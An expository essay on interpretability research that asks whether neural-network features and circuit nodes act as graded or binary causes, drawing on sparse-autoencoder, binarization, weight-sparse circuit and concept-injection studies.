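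Bricken and colleagues were not very worried about weak activations, because they expected the largest ones to affect the model's behaviour most. In a one-layer model this follows almost directly, since a feature's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation strength. They acknowledge that there is no conclusive argument for deeper models. Even when the effect is proportional, a weak activation can determine which of two tokens with similar logits the model predicts. If other features leave the logit for "Paris" 0.2 below the logit for "London", a feature with an activation of 0.2 that adds 0.4 to the "Paris" logit changes the prediction from "London" to "Paris".

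### Different contents at different strengths

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, argue that a single unit can carry different contents at different levels of activation. They recorded unit activations in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B on texts labelled by topic or emotion. A unit's activations on texts about one topic roughly followed a bell curve, and the curves for different topics often had different centres.

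One unit in Llama, for example, had activations near the centre of its distribution for news about microprocessors. Near the upper end, the texts were about technology with a business side, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, and near the lower end they mixed science with sports or world news. For a second unit, the texts in the middle were about business and those at the top were about technology.

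Haider and colleagues tested whether these ranges mattered to the models' behaviour by trying to erase one topic at a time. One method set the chosen units to zero on every text, while the other set a unit to zero only when its activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target topic. The table gives the falls in accuracy, in percentage points, for news topics (AG-News) and encyclopedia categories (DBPedia-14).

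| Model and texts | Target topic, whole unit | Target topic, range only | Other topics, whole unit | Other topics, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Erasing only the range removed the target topic almost as well and did less harm to the others. In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other topics.

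These results support the existence of ranges less strongly than they may seem to. The second method changes fewer activations, so it should do less harm even if the ranges meant nothing. A fairer comparison would also zero an equal number of activations chosen at random. The ranges must also overlap considerably. A range of 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the mean covers nearly 99% of a bell curve, and two curves of equal width have separate ranges only if their centres are more than five standard deviations apart. If such separation were typical, erasing one topic's range would leave the others almost untouched, but Llama's accuracy on other news topics fell by 48 points.

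Haider and colleagues report that in sparse autoencoders, too, masking only a range of a feature's activations did less collateral damage than masking the whole feature. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate contents that share a unit, and this result suggests that they do so incompletely. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, have since proposed a score for how well the activation distributions of different concepts separate, which lets researchers compare an autoencoder with the model it was trained on.

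### Intensity, confidence or mixture

The strength of a feature's activation could mean at least three things. It could measure the intensity of what the feature represents. It could measure the model's confidence that something is present, as a 70% chance of rain measures how likely rain is, not how heavy it will be. Or the feature could respond to several kinds of content, with different kinds typical at different strengths.

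Suppose a feature responds to angry text. The three readings predict different results when a researcher changes the text or sets the strength herself.

| Reading | Change in the text that should raise the strength | Effect of setting a middling strength |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | From plainly annoyed to plainly furious | Mildly angry continuations |
| Confidence | From possibly furious to plainly furious | Some furious continuations and some calm ones, or hedged ones |
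| Mixture | From one kind of content to another | Continuations about something other than anger |

The first two readings are easy to confuse because furious text is usually also more obviously angry. To separate them, she would need some texts whose writer is clearly but only slightly annoyed, and others whose writer could be either furious or joking.

The Arabic feature fits the intensity reading badly, since a character either is or isn't Arabic. The rising share of Arabic text at stronger activations could reflect growing confidence, or a mixture in which weak activations often respond to other content. A researcher can use the share to judge how confident to be that text is Arabic when she sees a given activation strength. The share measures the model's confidence only if later computations use the strength in the same way, for example by making Arabic characters more probable as the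 evidence for Arabic improves.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature also activates weakly on text that is plainly about a different bridge, and low confidence is a poor explanation for this. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the feature may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas. Under the label "the Golden Gate Bridge", the feature then represents a mixture of the bridge and related ideas. But the strengths could be determinates of a single property if we label the feature "resemblance to the Golden Gate Bridge", since other suspension bridges have that property to a lesser degree.

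The broader label can be tested, so it isn't just an ad hoc way to rescue the feature. If it is right, things more like the bridge should produce stronger activations, in an ordering like that of colors, where orange lies between red and yellow. If a hotel brochure activated the feature more than another red suspension bridge did, resemblance would be the wrong determinable. Templeton and colleagues also mention more mundane explanations of weak activations, including errors in the dictionary and interference between features whose directions aren't at right angles. In those cases the weak activations need not represent anything.

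A feature can have the same kind of effect at every strength even if different kinds of text activate it weakly and strongly. Suppose each unit of strength adds 0.5 to the logit of "Paris" and 0.25 to that of "France". A strength of 0.2 then adds 0.1 and 0.05, while a strength of 5 adds 2.5 and 1.25. Both favour the same words in the same proportion, whatever text caused them. Their effects can differ in kind only if later layers respond nonlinearly or combine the feature with others. So 0.2 and 5 may be degrees of one property when we explain the model's output, even if they aren't when we explain what the feature responds to.

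The case for a single threshold is strongest if activation strength measures the model's confidence that a property is present. The property itself is then either present or absent, and the threshold marks where the evidence is good enough to act on. Where to put it depends on how bad each of the two kinds of error is, as it did for the operators who wanted to block leaked passwords. But if the effect is a token probability that rises steadily with the model's confidence, its proportional cause is still the exact activation strength.

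When activations represent intensity, a threshold is appropriate only if the effect has one, as with the hook that gives way above 20 pounds. The feature itself has no point where mild anger becomes anger.

When a unit's activations mix several kinds of content, one threshold is enough if all the activations above it are for the content of interest, as is roughly true of references to the Golden Gate Bridge. One threshold isn't enough for the Llama unit whose mid-range activations are most typically for microprocessors. A threshold below the middle would count the business stories as microprocessor stories, and one above it would miss the microprocessor stories. A researcher needs two thresholds, and even those would leave errors where the distributions overlap.

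### Strengths that researchers set

Researchers often test a feature by clamping it, or holding it at a chosen strength while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum recorded activation, the model described itself as the bridge. When they clamped the transit feature to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

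This is good evidence that the features influence the output in ways that fit their labels. But the model never reaches the clamped strengths by itself, so the results are poor evidence about what strengths of 0.2 or 5 do. A feature could affect the output at a clamped strength and have no effect at these lower ones.

The effect at ten times the maximum need not be ten times the effect at the maximum. One reason is layer normalization, in which language models roughly divide a layer's activations by their overall size before later computations use them. Suppose the rest of a layer's activations have size 10 and are at right angles to a feature's direction. If we rescale the total to size 1, the parts are as follows.

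| Feature strength | Feature after rescaling | Everything else after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

Going from 1 to 10 raises the feature's contribution about sevenfold. Going from 10 to 100 raises it by only 41% but shrinks everything else to a seventh of its previous size, so the intervention mostly removes other information, such as what the user asked.

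An intervention can also push a feature below its natural range. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for errors in computer code to a large negative value, and the model, given faulty code, predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. This shows that the feature's direction has some influence on both sides of zero. But their encoder can't output negative numbers, so a feature with a negative value isn't active at all.

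Using only strengths that occur naturally doesn't entirely remove the problem. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to its highest observed value while their model continued a list of numbers from 1 to 10. The feature does reach that strength naturally, but probably not in combination with the other activations present in that case.

### An optimum at intermediate strength

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model best detected changes to its activations when the changes were of intermediate strength, much as some drugs work best at an intermediate dose. For each of 50 words, the researchers recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about that word, and subtracted the average for other words. They then added a multiple of the result to the model's activations and asked whether it detected an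 "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought was about.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded most often at strengths of 2 and 4. Even at the best layer and strength, it did so in only about 20% of trials. The commercial Claude models in the study never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. (For Google's Gemma 3 27B, a strength of 4 works best on this kind of task, but the two models' activations have different scales, so the shared number means little.)

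The researchers also checked whether the injections simply made "yes" more likely. They injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. At high enough strengths the answers became incoherent. The model mentioned the injected concept more often as the strength increased.

Injection strength can affect different outcomes in different ways. Mentions of the concept become more common as strength increases, which would allow an ordinal description. Correct detection is most common at intermediate strengths, so a stronger injection can make it either more or less likely. Neither "the concept was injected" nor "the concept was injected strongly" is therefore a good explanation of a correct report.

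These injections used concept vectors rather than autoencoder features, and a strength of 2 has meaning only relative to the vector it multiplies. The model detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

### Why the range has to be stated

A curve can look flat, steep or humped depending on which range of it we examine. In the Eiffel Tower example with sampling, the probability of "Paris" rises from 27% to 73% as *a* goes from 1 to 2, so a researcher who tests only that range will conclude that the exact activation matters. The probability rises only from 95% to 99% as *a* goes from 3 to 4, so someone who tests only those strengths may reasonably conclude that differences in strength hardly matter.

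Whether "on" is a good variable also depends on which activation strengths occur, as it did for the steep model. Suppose that on ordinary text *a* is always either 0 or between 3 and 4. The probability of "Paris" is then about 5% when the feature is off, and within about 2 percentage points of 97% when it is on, so "on" is a very good variable for this text. If a different kind of text produces activations between 1 and 2, "on" becomes a bad one.

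Extending the range upwards can cause a different failure. The formula *L* = 2*a* − 3 implies that "Paris" is practically certain at an activation of 40. In a real model the output might be incoherent by then, so that the probability of "Paris" rises and later falls. An ordinal variable could express the claim that a stronger activation never makes "Paris" less likely, but that claim would be true only within the natural range.

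A claim that a feature is binary or continuous therefore needs to specify a range of activations as well as an effect. For example, a researcher might report that any activation from 3 to 4 gives "Paris" a probability of at least 95% on sentences about the Eiffel Tower. Her claim wouldn't be refuted if clamping the feature to 40 produced nonsense, or if the model answered "London" on a sentence where the activation was 1.2, because both values are outside her range.

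## What happens when feature strengths are reduced to on and off?

If "the feature was on" is the proportional cause of an output, replacing one "on" value with another should leave the output unchanged. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model outputs "Paris" whenever *a* is above 1.5. Suppose *a* is 1, 2.7 or 3.5 on the sentences where the feature is active. Changing *a* from 2.7 to 3.5 leaves the token unchanged, but changing it from 2.7 to 1 turns "Paris" into "London", so "on" fails this test. "Above 1.5" passes because it covers only 2.7 and 3.5, which both produce "Paris". If the effect is instead the logit difference *L*, both descriptions fail, because raising *a* from 2.7 to 3.5 increases *L* from 2.4 to 4.

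This swap is one half of causal scrubbing, a method for checking explanations of neural networks that Chan and others proposed in 2022. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, illustrate it with a neuron whose value is supposedly above some number *x* exactly when the current token is a variable containing a string. If that is right, changing the neuron's value to any other naturally occurring value above *x* should not affect the model's performance. (Leo Gao also led the earlier work on TopK autoencoders, but this is a separate study.)

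Causal scrubbing also tests units that an explanation treats as irrelevant. A researcher should be able to give such a unit any value it takes on the training text without affecting performance. Interpreting the swap test requires a similar check, because a feature that later layers ignore would pass it. Passing shows that "on" is enough for the effect, in Yablo's sense. To show that the effect also requires the feature to be on, a researcher has to turn it off and see the output change.

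Most of the evidence comes from binarization, a cruder procedure that replaces every graded value with one of two values. Researchers have binarized the inputs to a separate classifier, trained new dictionaries whose features have only two values, and binarized the units of a model while it runs. Only the last directly tests the model's own causal structure.

### Binary inputs to a classifier

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, used a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For one layer at a time, they replaced every positive activation with 1 and trained a linear classifier on the result to recognise 20 kinds of object. The table gives the classifier's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well it ranks images that contain an object above images that don't.

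| Layer | Activations that are not zero | Score with graded values | Score with binary values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (convolutional) | 87.5% | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| 2 (convolutional) | 44.5% | 45.3 | 43.0 |
| 3 (convolutional) | 31.8% | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| 4 (convolutional) | 32.0% | 54.5 | 51.5 |
| 5 (convolutional) | 27.7% | 65.6 | 60.8 |
| 6 (fully connected) | 16.1% | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| 7 (fully connected) | 21.6% | 74.1 | 73.7 |

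Agrawal and colleagues conclude that magnitude is largely unimportant. That fits the last two layers best, where the score fell by less than half a point. The score fell by nearly 5 points in layer 5 and by 7 points, almost a third, in layer 1. A cutoff at zero puts seven in eight of layer 1's activations on the same side, so a higher cutoff might have preserved more.

Even if reducing the units to on and off barely hurt performance, the strength of each unit could still matter, because a classifier can combine many units. For most kinds of object, Agrawal and colleagues needed 30 to 40 of the 256 filters in layer 5 to reach 90% of the full performance. Suppose three units turn on when an object's furriness passes 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Each unit is only on or off, but the number that are on gives the furriness to the nearest step. The classifier also learned its weights from the binary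 values, whereas the later layers of the original network learned theirs from graded ones and might do much worse if they received only zeros and ones.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tried something similar with JumpReLU features from Gemma 2 models, using classifiers to detect toxic text, harmful prompts and attempts to get round a model's safety training. They added up each feature's strengths over all the tokens of a text and recorded a 1 if the total was above 1. Classifiers with these binary inputs beat both a method based on word counts and one that used the language model's activations directly. Classifiers that used only the 20 or 50 strongest features per token, with graded strengths, sometimes did slightly better.

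The binary variable in this experiment is whether a feature's total strength across tokens passes a cutoff, not whether the feature was on at all. A feature with a strength of 0.6 on each of two tokens counts as present, while one with a strength of 0.9 on a single token counts as absent (assuming their JumpReLU thresholds are low enough to allow such strengths).

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a less favourable result for binary inputs, which did worse than graded ones. This experiment also used a cutoff of 1, but applied it to a feature's strongest activation in the text instead of the total. That may explain the different results. A total grows with the length of the text, which is irrelevant to whether the text is toxic, so discarding its exact size may lose little useful information. The strongest activation is the feature's actual strength on one token, so discarding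 it may lose more.

Another of Gallifant and colleagues' experiments shows that good prediction is weak evidence about causes. They trained classifiers to predict whether the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would answer a factual question correctly. Features from the 2-billion-parameter model predicted this nearly as well as the larger model's own features, and sometimes better, even though nothing inside the smaller model causes the larger one's answers. Presumably both models' features reflect how difficult the question is. Similarly, when binary features predict as well as graded ones, this shows that they retain the relevant information, but not that the language model uses it in binary form.

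### Dictionaries with only two values

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) set out to remove graded strengths from features. Like the Arabic and transit features, many features are harder to interpret when they are weakly active. One feature in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, was active inside docstrings, the explanatory notes in Python code, in the top seven deciles of its activation range. In the lower deciles it was active in various texts unrelated to code. Quirke and colleagues reasoned that if a dictionary can use variations in strength to store information unrelated to a feature's label, features without those variations should be easier to interpret.

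They therefore trained TopK dictionaries, mostly transcoders, that set each of the *k* values they keep to 1 if it is positive, so that a feature adds either its whole direction to the output or nothing.

Quirke and colleagues compared binary dictionaries with graded dictionaries that had the same number of active features. When they substituted a dictionary's output for the real one in the language model, the binary dictionaries harmed the model's predictions more. We should expect this, since the same number of features carries less information without their strengths.

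To measure interpretability, they had another language model write an explanation of a feature from examples and then use that explanation to predict where the feature was active in new texts. In the version they call fuzzing, the model is given a highlighted token and predicts whether the feature is active on it. The binary features in the 135-million-parameter model matched or beat the graded ones at every layer and every *k* when all features were weighted equally, but often did worse when features were weighted in proportion to how often they were active.

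Weighting matters because the binary dictionaries contained some extremely frequent features that were hard to interpret. In one layer, the most frequent feature was active on more than half of all tokens, whereas no graded feature in that layer was active on more than 10%. A few such features barely change an unweighted average, but they account for a large share of the dictionary's activity on any given token.

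In a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, however, the binary features scored higher even after weighting, with 0.80 against 0.66 on fuzzing and 0.70 against 0.67 on a similar test that judges whole passages. This was a single training run, so it may not be typical, but it is a reason not to assume that frequent features always cancel the gain.

Quirke and colleagues also measured how well a classifier could recognise concepts from a few features. They write that binary dictionaries did worse than graded ones at first, and better after fine-tuning that made the language model's outputs more like the originals, but this does not seem to match their table of results.

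| Layer | Graded, before fine-tuning | Binary, before | Graded, after fine-tuning | Binary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

The binary dictionaries were ahead in three of the four layers both before and after fine-tuning. Averaged over the four layers, they led by 1.7 points before and 1.9 after, so fine-tuning hardly affected the comparison.

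High interpretability scores don't guarantee that a binary feature is on exactly when its label applies. One feature with perfect scores was labeled "search" and related words, but Quirke and colleagues found that it was off for several occurrences of those words. The scores didn't reflect this because the negative examples were random texts, few of which are about searching.

### Where the lost strengths may go

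Quirke and colleagues suspect that the very frequent features hold the information that weak activations used to carry. To see how this could work, suppose a graded feature represents anger and takes whole-number strengths from 0 to 7. Three binary features with the same direction and lengths of 1, 2 and 4 can reproduce all of these strengths. For example, a strength of 5 is 4 + 1.

This is how computers write numbers, and it is efficient, but the feature of length 1 is on at strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 7 and off at 2, 4 and 6. It would be active in half of all angry texts, some mild and some furious, and somebody who looked through them would find no pattern. Seven features of length 1 would be much easier to understand, because each could stand for "at least this angry". But the angriest texts would then need seven active features instead of three. Training that rewards accurate reconstruction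 from few active features would favour the version that is harder to read. (Nobody has shown that the frequent features in SmolLM2 work like this.)

Very frequent features may not be inevitable. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its binary autoencoders for Llama 3.2 avoid them. Training penalizes the features' entropy across a batch of inputs instead of fixing the number of active features for each token. A feature that is on for half the inputs therefore receives a much larger penalty than one that is on for 1% of them. Training also penalizes features that tend to vary together.

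In layer 11 of the 1-billion-parameter model, this method produced 5,464 active features, compared with 3,417 for a TopK autoencoder. Its features had a lower average interpretability score, 0.36 against 0.44. Cho and colleagues think this is because their method also finds complex features that are hard to describe in words. Some of them could also be fragments of a graded quantity, like the digits in the anger example.

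These scores are hard to compare with those for SmolLM2. Cho and colleagues measure how active a feature is on a token by the base-2 logarithm of the distance between the feature's value and its average. When a feature that is on for 1% of inputs is on, it gets almost 0, the maximum, while one that is on for 90% gets −3.3. Frequent features therefore seldom count as highly active when they are on, but they have the most influence on the weighted scores for SmolLM2.

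Cho and colleagues also tried restoring some of the information about feature strength. They read two, three or four binary features together as the digits of one number and multiplied a single direction by that number. The table shows the results for layer 11.

| Digits | Possible values | Reconstruction error | Active features | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 0.360 |
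| 2 | 4 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 0.376 |

Going from two values to four accounted for three quarters of the reduction in error. The number of active features fell by almost half between the first row and the last. Cho and colleagues say this is because a binary code splits a continuous attribute into several features, which the extra digits merge again.

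Giving each feature a few possible values instead of two reconstructs this layer much better, but sixteen values work little better than eight. The values aren't necessarily degrees of a single quantity, because each digit depends on its own weighted sum of the layer's activations. A feature could go from 1 to 2 because two unrelated things changed. Adding digits also gives the autoencoder more parameters, which may explain part of the improvement.

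Kola Ayonrinde and colleagues used a much finer division. According to Quirke and colleagues, Ayonrinde's group trained an autoencoder in the usual way and then rounded its activations to 8 bits, which allows up to 256 values, to describe a layer as compactly as possible. In the Eiffel Tower example, rounding to 256 evenly spaced values between 0 and 4 would change *L* by less than 0.02, so it could change the token only if the two logits were almost equal. Rounding this finely removes needless decimal places and keeps nearly all of the strengths' effect.

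If a binary dictionary reconstructed a layer perfectly, we would know that a suitable set of binary features can describe the layer, just as enough binary digits can describe any whole number. The layer's own features could still be graded. To find out whether the model depends on how strong those features are, we have to change their strengths.

### Binarizing a running model

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues came closest to doing this, with models they had designed to be easy to analyze. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code. Transformers normally connect each unit to many others, but the researchers forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

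They then chose 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could perform it to a fixed standard while everything outside the circuit was held at its average value. Disabling only the circuit severely impaired performance on the task.

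To binarize a circuit, Gao and colleagues put a step function at every node, meaning every point where they could measure or change an activation. If the node's activation is *x*, later computations receive

*ℓ* if *x* < (*ℓ* + *r*)/2, and *r* otherwise

They found starting values for *ℓ* and *r* by trying cutoffs a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from the node's lowest observed activation to its highest. For each cutoff, *ℓ* was the average of the activations below it and *r* the average of those above it. They kept the pair that harmed performance least.

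Suppose a node's activations are 0, 1, 3 and 8, and each is replaced by the mean of its group, *ℓ* below the cutoff or *r* above it. With a cutoff at 2, *ℓ* is 0.5 and *r* is 5.5, so the 3 becomes 5.5. With a cutoff at 4, *ℓ* is about 1.3 and *r* is 8, so the 3 becomes 1.3. Whether 3 counts as high or low depends on which cutoff lets the model perform the task better, unlike with a JumpReLU threshold.

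When a feature's strength is reduced to two values, neither has to be zero. In the circuit for closing strings, one unit is positive after a double quotation mark and negative after a single one. Calling these two states "on" and "off" would be misleading, because each represents a kind of quotation mark.

Gao and colleagues report that they could often binarize the circuits, though the results were very noisy. Binarization tended to work better in models with more total parameters when the number of nonzero weights stayed the same. It also generally worked better with more nonzero weights when the total stayed the same. This second trend is surprising because fewer nonzero weights make circuits smaller, and Gao and colleagues use small circuits as their main measure of interpretability.

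This may be because a circuit with few units and connections has to carry more information in each activation, while a larger one can spread the same information over several units. If so, explaining a network means choosing between a few graded causes and a larger number of binary ones, much as in the anger example.

Some nodes were hard to binarize but easy to understand. One took three values, for being outside a list, inside a list, or inside a nested list. The values of others rose steadily through a text, so that the model paid more attention to recent tokens. An ordinal variable suits the first node, and a continuous one suits the others.

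### What the step function leaves untested

Gao and colleagues introduced the steps gradually during training, so the experiment was not a pure test of a finished model. They used a parameter that falls from 1, where activations pass through unchanged, to 0, where the step is complete. Halfway through, it is already down to about 0.03. The circuit could adapt to coarser values during training, so its success shows that the task can run on binary values after some adjustment, but not that it did so before. In earlier work, Alex Tamkin and colleagues adjusted a network much more, inserting layers of on-off features and fine-tuning the network to use them. Binary causes may therefore be right for the new network even if they were not right for the old one.

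Replacing activations with their average is also a weaker test than swapping them. Suppose the feature for "Paris" has an activation of 4 in a sentence where the model outputs "Paris" if the activation is above 2.5, and an activation of 2 in another where the threshold is 1.5. Replacing both activations with their average, 3, leaves both outputs unchanged. Swapping them gives the first sentence an activation of 2, so the model outputs "London". The step function can therefore succeed in a circuit that fails the swap test when the activation is higher in the sentence with the higher threshold.

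Failure is also hard to interpret, because the steps go in at every node at once, so a rise in the average loss doesn't show whether one strength mattered a lot or many mattered slightly. Gao and colleagues say that some of their circuits meet the stricter interchange condition but many do not, and that their method "offers some signs of life, but does not perform well" on it.

The tasks probably made success more likely, because each has two possible continuations, and crossing a threshold is often the proportional cause of a choice between two options. The same node could need graded values on the rest of the training text, where the model has to assign probabilities to thousands of tokens.

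### Does strength smuggle in information?

Quirke and colleagues worried that graded strengths carry information that a feature's label doesn't cover. They removed this source of uninterpretable information by making features either on or off, but the uninterpretable information seemed to reappear in features that were on frequently. They call this a negative result and don't recommend binary dictionaries for most purposes. They suspect that neural activations unavoidably respond to several unrelated things.

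The worry seems justified, since weak activations often occur on text that the label doesn't fit. The more pessimistic conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the larger SmolLM2 model and the entropy penalty for Llama both gave better results than the experiments that suggested that conclusion. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that binary dictionaries may also need many more features than they used.

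Information that looks uninterpretable in a binary dictionary may have been clear before binarization. For example, a person can easily understand how angry a text is from the strength of a single feature, but not from a feature that is on for odd strengths and off for even ones. Quirke and colleagues suggest that future dictionaries could mix binary and continuous features, since each suits different concepts.

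A researcher also can't ignore the features she can't interpret. Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of one binary transcoder by interpretability, divided them into groups with about the same total number of activations, and ablated one group at a time. All but two groups, both very interpretable, mattered about equally to the model's predictions. An explanation that cited only the interpretable features would therefore leave out real causes, which is Woodward's fault of omission.

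A new dictionary can learn extra features to replace the strengths it has lost, but a circuit has a fixed set of nodes, so lost strengths are harder to replace unnoticed. Removing a strength that the task needs will therefore worsen the circuit's performance, except to the extent that the existing nodes learn to compensate during training.

For a single feature, swapping strengths in the unaltered model would be even more informative. Suppose that swaps within the docstring feature's top seven deciles did not change the next token, but swaps between those deciles and the lower ones often did. The proportional variable for that token would then be binary, with a cutoff near the bottom of the top seven deciles. If swaps within the top seven deciles also changed the token, the strengths would matter even where the label fits perfectly.

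## How do networks turn a graded quantity into a yes-or-no decision?

A network can compute a graded quantity in one layer and compare it with a threshold in a later one. A circuit in the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues does this to decide whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or two. The circuit has few enough parts to trace from input to output, which shows where the graded quantity becomes a choice. Binarizing every node at once shows only whether a circuit still works with two values per node.

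### Counting brackets by taking an average

A flat list such as [1, 2] ends with "]", and a nested list such as [[1, 2], [3, 4]] ends with "]]". Given an unfinished list, the model has to predict which ending comes next.

A transformer has a list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads these lists and adds to them. Each place in the list is called a channel. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head scores the current token and every earlier one by multiplying a "query" from the current token by a "key" from the token it is scoring. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to *e* raised to the score. The head then outputs the weighted average of the "values" it computes from those tokens.

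The bracket circuit has three steps:

1. **Detection.** Every open bracket puts a signal on three channels.
2. **Averaging.** A head in layer 2 combines the three channels into one value, which is high at open brackets. Its queries are close to zero, so all tokens get about the same score and the same weight. The head therefore outputs the plain average of the bracket signal over the text so far, and writes it to a single channel. The size of this number represents how deeply the list is nested.
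3. **Thresholding.** A head in layer 4 uses the depth signal as its query. This head also has an attention sink, an extra term in the softmax that takes up weight but contributes no value. In a flat list the scores are far below the sink, so the head outputs almost nothing. In a nested list they are far above it, and the head writes a positive number to a channel that favours "]]".

The third step is a steep curve rather than a jump. If the head could attend to only the sink and one other token, with scores *k* and *s*, the token's weight would be 1/(1 + *e*^(*k* − *s*)). That is 0.7% when the token's score is 5 below the sink's, 50% when they are equal and 99.3% when it is 5 above. The head's output is close to binary only because the token scores on these lists are not close to the sink's.

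The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it is more entangled with the rest of the network than this suggests. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that have another 1,217 edges. They also removed layer 3's contribution to the depth channel and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. Layer 3 seems only to amplify the same signal. Replacing its contribution with a multiple of layer 2's (plus a constant) raised the model's loss by 0.0007 per token, while deleting it raised the loss by 0.004.

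### What "nested or not" leaves out

The depth node has three meaningful values, but the layer 4 head responds the same way to two of them, "outside a list" and "in a flat list". A binary variable is therefore enough to explain the choice of closing token. Explaining an effect that differed between flat lists and ordinary code would require all three values.

But the channel carries an average, which depends on how much text there is. Suppose the bracket signal is 1 on an open bracket and 0 on every other token, and the model outputs "]]" when the average is above 0.15.

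| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | Yes |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | Yes |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] | No |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray open brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | ]] | No |

The variable "nested or not" gives the wrong output in the last two rows. With *n* tokens, the average is 1/*n* for the flat list and 2/*n* for the nested one, so a threshold of 0.15 classifies both correctly only when *n* is between 7 and 13. A lower threshold would suit longer texts, but the longest text it classified correctly would still be only about twice as long as the shortest.

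The real model makes both mistakes. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that stray brackets would mislead the model, and a code comment containing unmatched open brackets did make it close a flat list with "]]". They also got it to close nested lists with a single bracket by making the lists very long. This second error closely tracked the fall in the depth channel's activation, and it occurred in the full model as well as in the extracted circuit. Dense transformers of similar ability made the same error on long lists, so it is unlikely to be specific to models with sparse weights, though this doesn't show that the dense models contain the same circuit.

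### Thresholds that move with the context

"The average was above 0.15" gives the right output in all four rows of the table, although it is as binary as "the list was nested". The first variable puts a threshold on the signal that the later head reads, while the second divides texts by a property that the signal tracks only at some lengths.

The legal blood alcohol limit is similarly a concentration, so the number of drinks that puts someone over it depends on the person's size. Having three drinks may be exactly proportional to one woman's failing a breath test, but not to her larger brother's failing one. In the bracket example, the model outputs "]]" after two open brackets in a text of 10 tokens, but only after four in a text of 20.

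So a coarse cause can be proportional but unstable, in this case because it depends on the length of the text. If all the texts have about 10 tokens, "at least two open brackets" satisfies both of Yablo's conditions, because it is enough for the model to output "]]" and nothing less would be enough. Neither condition requires the boundary to stay the same in longer texts. A researcher can restrict the claim to a range of lengths or replace it with the graded explanation that the model outputs "]]" when open brackets make up a large enough share of the text. This explanation covers more cases and also accounts for the model's mistakes.

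Testing a circuit only on its own task is unlikely to reveal this kind of instability. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) observe in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that the dominant methods for finding circuits study how components act on inputs for one specific behaviour. If those inputs all have similar lengths, a fixed threshold will look better than it is.

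Such circuits may also not describe the original model at all. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three language tasks. The extraction method also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for the nonsense task of following a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". In another task, the model had to choose between "him" and "her" to refer to the first of two people. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits nearly always chose the wrong pronoun.

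Drori criticizes the extraction method, not weight-sparse training. Drori's experiments also mostly set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. The bracket circuit has better support than the circuits Drori tested because it led to a correct prediction of an unexpected error in the full model, which would be unlikely if the circuit were only an artifact of the extraction method.

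### Swapping one variable between two inputs

Researchers can also guess which variables a model uses and check whether it behaves accordingly. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this with Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $2.50 and $7.50, and then gave it a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

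Their method uses interchange interventions. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces some of the base's activations with the corresponding ones from the source. She makes the same swap in the proposed algorithm and checks whether the model and the algorithm give the same answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which they agree.

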